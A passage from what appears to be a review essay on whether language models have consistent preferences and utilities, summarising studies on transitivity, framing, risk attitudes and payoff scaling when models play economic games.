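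Ford and colleagues assumed that the utility of an offer is the value of the item minus its price. They let each item have any value, but none of the six models passed. Five failed with all nine descriptions of what a person wanted, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed with four. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was 1.6–6.1% of the price for flights and apartments and 18.9–44.9% for hotels, although the hotel questions had a different design. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers in 2–13% of comparisons. These figures use average answers, so asking more often would not remove the conflict.

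The mismatch resembles that of the gamblers in Las Vegas, who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Ford and colleagues collected no answers from people, so we can't tell whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for. A model that imitated its owner perfectly would fail the test if she would fail it herself, and passing wouldn't show that the model had her values right. Ford and colleagues recommend checking a model's judgements against those of real people where possible.

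When an owner can state a simple preference, the agent may not need to estimate it. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, told three OpenAI models which preference to follow and had them choose between divisions of money. All three always followed instructions to favour equality or their own income. When told to maximise the other player's income, GPT-3 did so in only 1 of 30 tries and GPT-4 in all 30.

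### Whether agents should aim to satisfy preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal for AI systems. They call the usual approach "preferentist". It assumes that people roughly maximise a utility function and that rational agents maximise expected utility. On this view, an AI system should therefore maximise the satisfaction of one person's preferences or many people's combined preferences.

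Critics of modelling people as noisy utility maximizers object that people's mistakes are systematic, so random noise doesn't capture them. People may also hold values that they can't trade off against each other, and they construct preferences from reasons as they go. An agent that learns a utility function from its owner's choices learns what she concluded in those situations, but not the reasons that would guide her in a new one. The goal of satisfying her preferences also doesn't settle what the agent should do when those preferences change or conflict, for example if she refuses an anaesthetic and then begs for it.

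Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that an advanced AI system need not maximise expected utility, partly because agents with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation. They propose that a system should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. A shopping agent might then have to ask its owner before any unusually large purchase, even if it assigned a very high probability to the owner wanting the item.

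This is a good argument against assuming that an estimated utility function fully captures what an owner wants. It is a weaker argument against using payoffs in game theory. Agents that follow role standards will still interact in markets, and to predict the outcome we need to know what each would choose. If the standards settle every choice consistently, a utility function can represent those choices. If they leave some choices open, the agent has incomplete preferences, and the weaker results for such players apply. The people negotiating the standards may also disagree about how much weight each one deserves, which raises Conitzer's merging problem again.

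### Utilities that nobody wrote

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the first large claim that training gives language models coherent utilities. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, pooled the answers, and fitted a random utility model.

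The fit improved as the models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. These models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility, even when they had to work out the probabilities themselves, as with the winner of a future election. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the utilities were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's, which implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life.

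The models had to reply with "A" or "B", so they could not report that they had no preference. Mazeika and colleagues treated decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but forced choices can't reveal incompleteness in models or in people. Pooling the two orders also hides some behaviour, since a model that always picked the first option would appear to be indifferent between all 500 outcomes.

The results on delayed payments are evidence against well-defined preferences. GPT-4o discounted future money at a rate that fell as the delay grew, and this pattern fitted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The larger models ranked outcomes more consistently, but their answers about time fitted the kind of agent Strotz described, whose preferences change as a payment comes closer.

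### Testing the axioms one at a time

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

A language model gives a score to every word or word fragment that could come next, and then picks one at random by the logit rule. For people, this rule is only an assumption, but for a language model it is part of the program, and a setting called temperature fixes the amount of noise. Seven of the twelve models let researchers read the scores directly, so Buchanan and Foster could look for inconsistencies without any noise from sampling. A score of 1 is perfect on each of their tests:

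| Test | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Favours an investment with a higher return and less risk | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Switches preference smoothly as an investment improves | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transitivity | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Keeps the same odds between two options when a worse third is added | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Treats two identical investments alike | 0.00 | 0.84 |

The models ranked investments quite consistently, but how strongly they favoured one over another depended on the presentation. A score of 0.5 on the fourth test corresponds to a third option that triples the odds between the other two, or cuts them to a third. When both options were the same investment, several models almost always picked the same letter. This is harmless when the options are identical, as Buchanan and Foster point out, but it could decide a choice between options of nearly equal value. Their completeness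 test measured only how often a model replied with one of the permitted letters, so it didn't test for incomparable options.

All twelve models disliked risk, some much more than others. Buchanan and Foster represent an investment's utility as μ − β(μ² + σ²), where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. They estimate β at about 0.003 for Qwen 3 14B and 0.007 for GPT-4o. Suppose one investment has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another has 12% and 35%. By these estimates, Qwen would usually take the riskier one and GPT-4o the safer one. If an owner doesn't tell her agent how much risk to take, its attitude to risk therefore depends on which model it runs on.

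Buchanan and Foster trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, towards two chosen values of β, and its later choices closely matched both targets. Designers can apparently train at least this kind of preference into a language model.

### One ranking, several or none

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models compare 50 items, two at a time, on each of four questions: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording and the order of the items. In nearly every case, the models violated strong stochastic transitivity more than a single ranking with independent noise could explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a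 male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings to each model, treating each answer as if it might come from a different member of a committee. The mixture often predicted new comparisons better than a single ranking did. The number of rankings needed varied a lot. On the question about the runaway car, Gemma 4 31B needed only one, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed almost five. Some of the variety came from confusion about facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among American cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, but Denver is 19th.

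But strong stochastic transitivity can also be violated when some pairs are easier to compare than others, so violations are weak evidence for several rankings. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors that are related across comparisons could look like several rankings.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models judge which of two moral violations was worse. The violations concerned seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical safety. Six groups of short scenarios, each presented in two orders, gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. The researchers examined each set separately before pooling any of them. They read the probability of each answer from the model, so random sampling did not affect the results.

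Of the 60 sets, 36 satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, so a single ranking could describe which answer was more likely in each pair. The model followed the ranking with a probability of at least 90% on every pair in only eight sets. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order of the two scenarios changed the ranking or the way the choices failed to form one.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all the scenarios and orders, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. For three of these models, the ranking matched none that they had produced in any single set. A made-up example shows how averaging can do this. Suppose a model ranks A above B above C, but the option it sees first gets a bonus of 30 percentage points:

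| | One order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A over B | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Chooses B over C | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Chooses A over C | 40% | 100% | 70% |

In each order, the model's usual choices form a cycle, but averaging across the orders gives the ranking A, B, C. If the bonus is just a measurement artifact, averaging removes it and leaves the preference, which is why Buchanan and Foster corrected for position. But an agent in a market usually sees each choice in only one order, so the average may not describe what it does there.

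This partly reconciles the studies. Mazeika and colleagues pooled results from both orders of presenting the options and compared very different outcomes, many presumably far apart in utility, so a bias towards one position would rarely change the overall ranking. Wasson and colleagues kept the results for each order separate and tested models on choices between competing moral principles, where a small bias can matter more.

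Only 13 of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets could have come from a mixture of rankings, whereas Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures often predict better than one ranking. These findings can both be true, because Wasson and colleagues required an exact fit, and a mixture can predict better than a single noisy ranking without fitting exactly. For example, no mixture of rankings could produce the choices of a model that always chooses A over B and B over C, but A over C only half the time, since every ranking in the mixture would have to place A above C. Those choices still satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over wordings and orders, so some of the rankings they found may apply only to particular wordings or orders.

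### Choices that don't become incentives

A ranking that predicts a model's choices may not predict its other behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The outcomes the models chose among were government policies and numbers of lives saved, either of people of various religions or nationalities or of animals of various species.

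The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman compared entries written for an outcome that the model ranked highly with entries written for one that it ranked low, and other language models judged the quality without knowing which was which. They ran the same kind of comparison with other changes to the prompt:

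| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Direct appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when the prompt asked them to, and the judges noticed the difference. Harmful outcomes lowered the quality of their work, so consequences had some influence. But in three of the four groups of outcomes, high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes alike saved lives, and a model might work equally hard for either. The result therefore doesn't rule out that incentives affect effort, but it does show that a ranking can predict choices between outcomes almost perfectly and still predict almost nothing about effort.

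This is compatible with what Mazeika and colleagues found with open-ended questions, because naming a painting to save is still a choice between outcomes. But a modeller uses a payoff table to predict which action an agent will take to bring about an outcome. Filling the table with utilities from a questionnaire therefore assumes that the agent will act on those utilities in the game. The same assumption often failed for humans when Blanco and colleagues used people's choices in one game to predict their play in another.

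### The same game in different words

Like people, language models respond to how a game is described. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) reanalysed data on three older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models cooperated about 31 percentage points more often when the prompt described a game as sharing between friends than when it described the game as a business deal. Students showed a difference of about the same size between the Community Game and the Wall Street Game.

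Newer experiments suggest that single words can matter even more. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that changed the prompt for a prisoner's dilemma step by step. The larger models cooperated all or nearly all of the time as long as the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, whatever the story or the payoffs. When the actions were called Circle and Square instead, all four models played an erratic mixture of the two.

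*GT-HarmBench* (2026) found that adding explicit payoffs to a realistic story changed how 14 models played the prisoner's dilemma and a similar game. On average, they played a Nash equilibrium more often, by 7.7 percentage points, and less often chose what was best for the players as a group, by 10.6 points. In prisoner's dilemmas that consisted of payoffs alone, the average rate of equilibrium play was 91%.

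All of these changes might alter what a model treats as the outcome. Betraying a friend may be worse than outbidding a business rival, for example, in which case the games aren't really the same. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, made a change that is less open to this objection. They multiplied all the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma by the same number, ranging from 0.01 to 1,000. If the payoffs are utilities, this only changes the unit. Five models each played ten-round games against a copy of themselves in five languages, making 200,000 decisions in total.

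| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Under the logit rule, a noisy player should defect more in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma as the payoffs grow. Grok and GPT instead cooperated more as the payoffs grew from fractions to ordinary sizes. Han and colleagues note that the prompt also contained a story about a police interrogation, which didn't change with the payoffs. If the models' choices depended on something in the story as well as on the stated penalties, changing the scale would change how much the penalties mattered relative to the story.

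Telling a model what to care about didn't reliably make it act accordingly. Each prompt included the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when called cooperative, while Qwen and Grok cooperated more when called selfish at every scale. Perhaps the models sometimes took "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the police, but the experiment didn't test this, and it wouldn't explain why the size of the penalties matters.

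### Language models as players

A modeller can still assign payoffs to a language model, but she should estimate them using the same wording, labels, units and language that the agent will see when it plays the game. Unlike a person, a language model can play thousands of times with no memory of earlier runs, so she can check whether payoffs estimated from some versions of the game predict play in others. If the agent may see several versions, she can treat the wording as private information, as with players who think of the game under different names. She also needs to repeat the measurements for each new language model. Many of the models in these experiments were small, and several of the experiments did not let them reason before answering, so the numbers may not hold for stronger agents.

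An opponent may also control the wording. A trader who knew about the 30-point bonus in the made-up example could order the options so that the agent usually preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, and then charge for each exchange. The designer could protect the agent by having it compare each pair in both orders and average the results. The player is then the whole system, including the averaging, and its preferences can be more consistent than those of the language model inside it. Averaging over orders wouldn't protect against changes in labels or units, so the system would have to standardise those too.

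Another solution is to write an explicit utility function and use the language model only to translate the owner's wishes into numbers. This gives the agent well-defined preferences, but Ford and colleagues' results suggest that the numbers would depend on which questions the system asked.

The modeller also has to decide how many players there are. Conitzer imagines two self-driving cars of the same make that meet on the road and can each drive aggressively or defensively. They face a prisoner's dilemma in which driving aggressively is defecting. Because the cars run the same program, they are sure to act alike. Most game theorists would still call aggression the rational choice, since neither car's action causes the other's. But the manufacturer chooses for both cars, so it can program them to drive defensively. If the cars came from rival manufacturers, each company would again have a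 reason to make its own cars aggressive.
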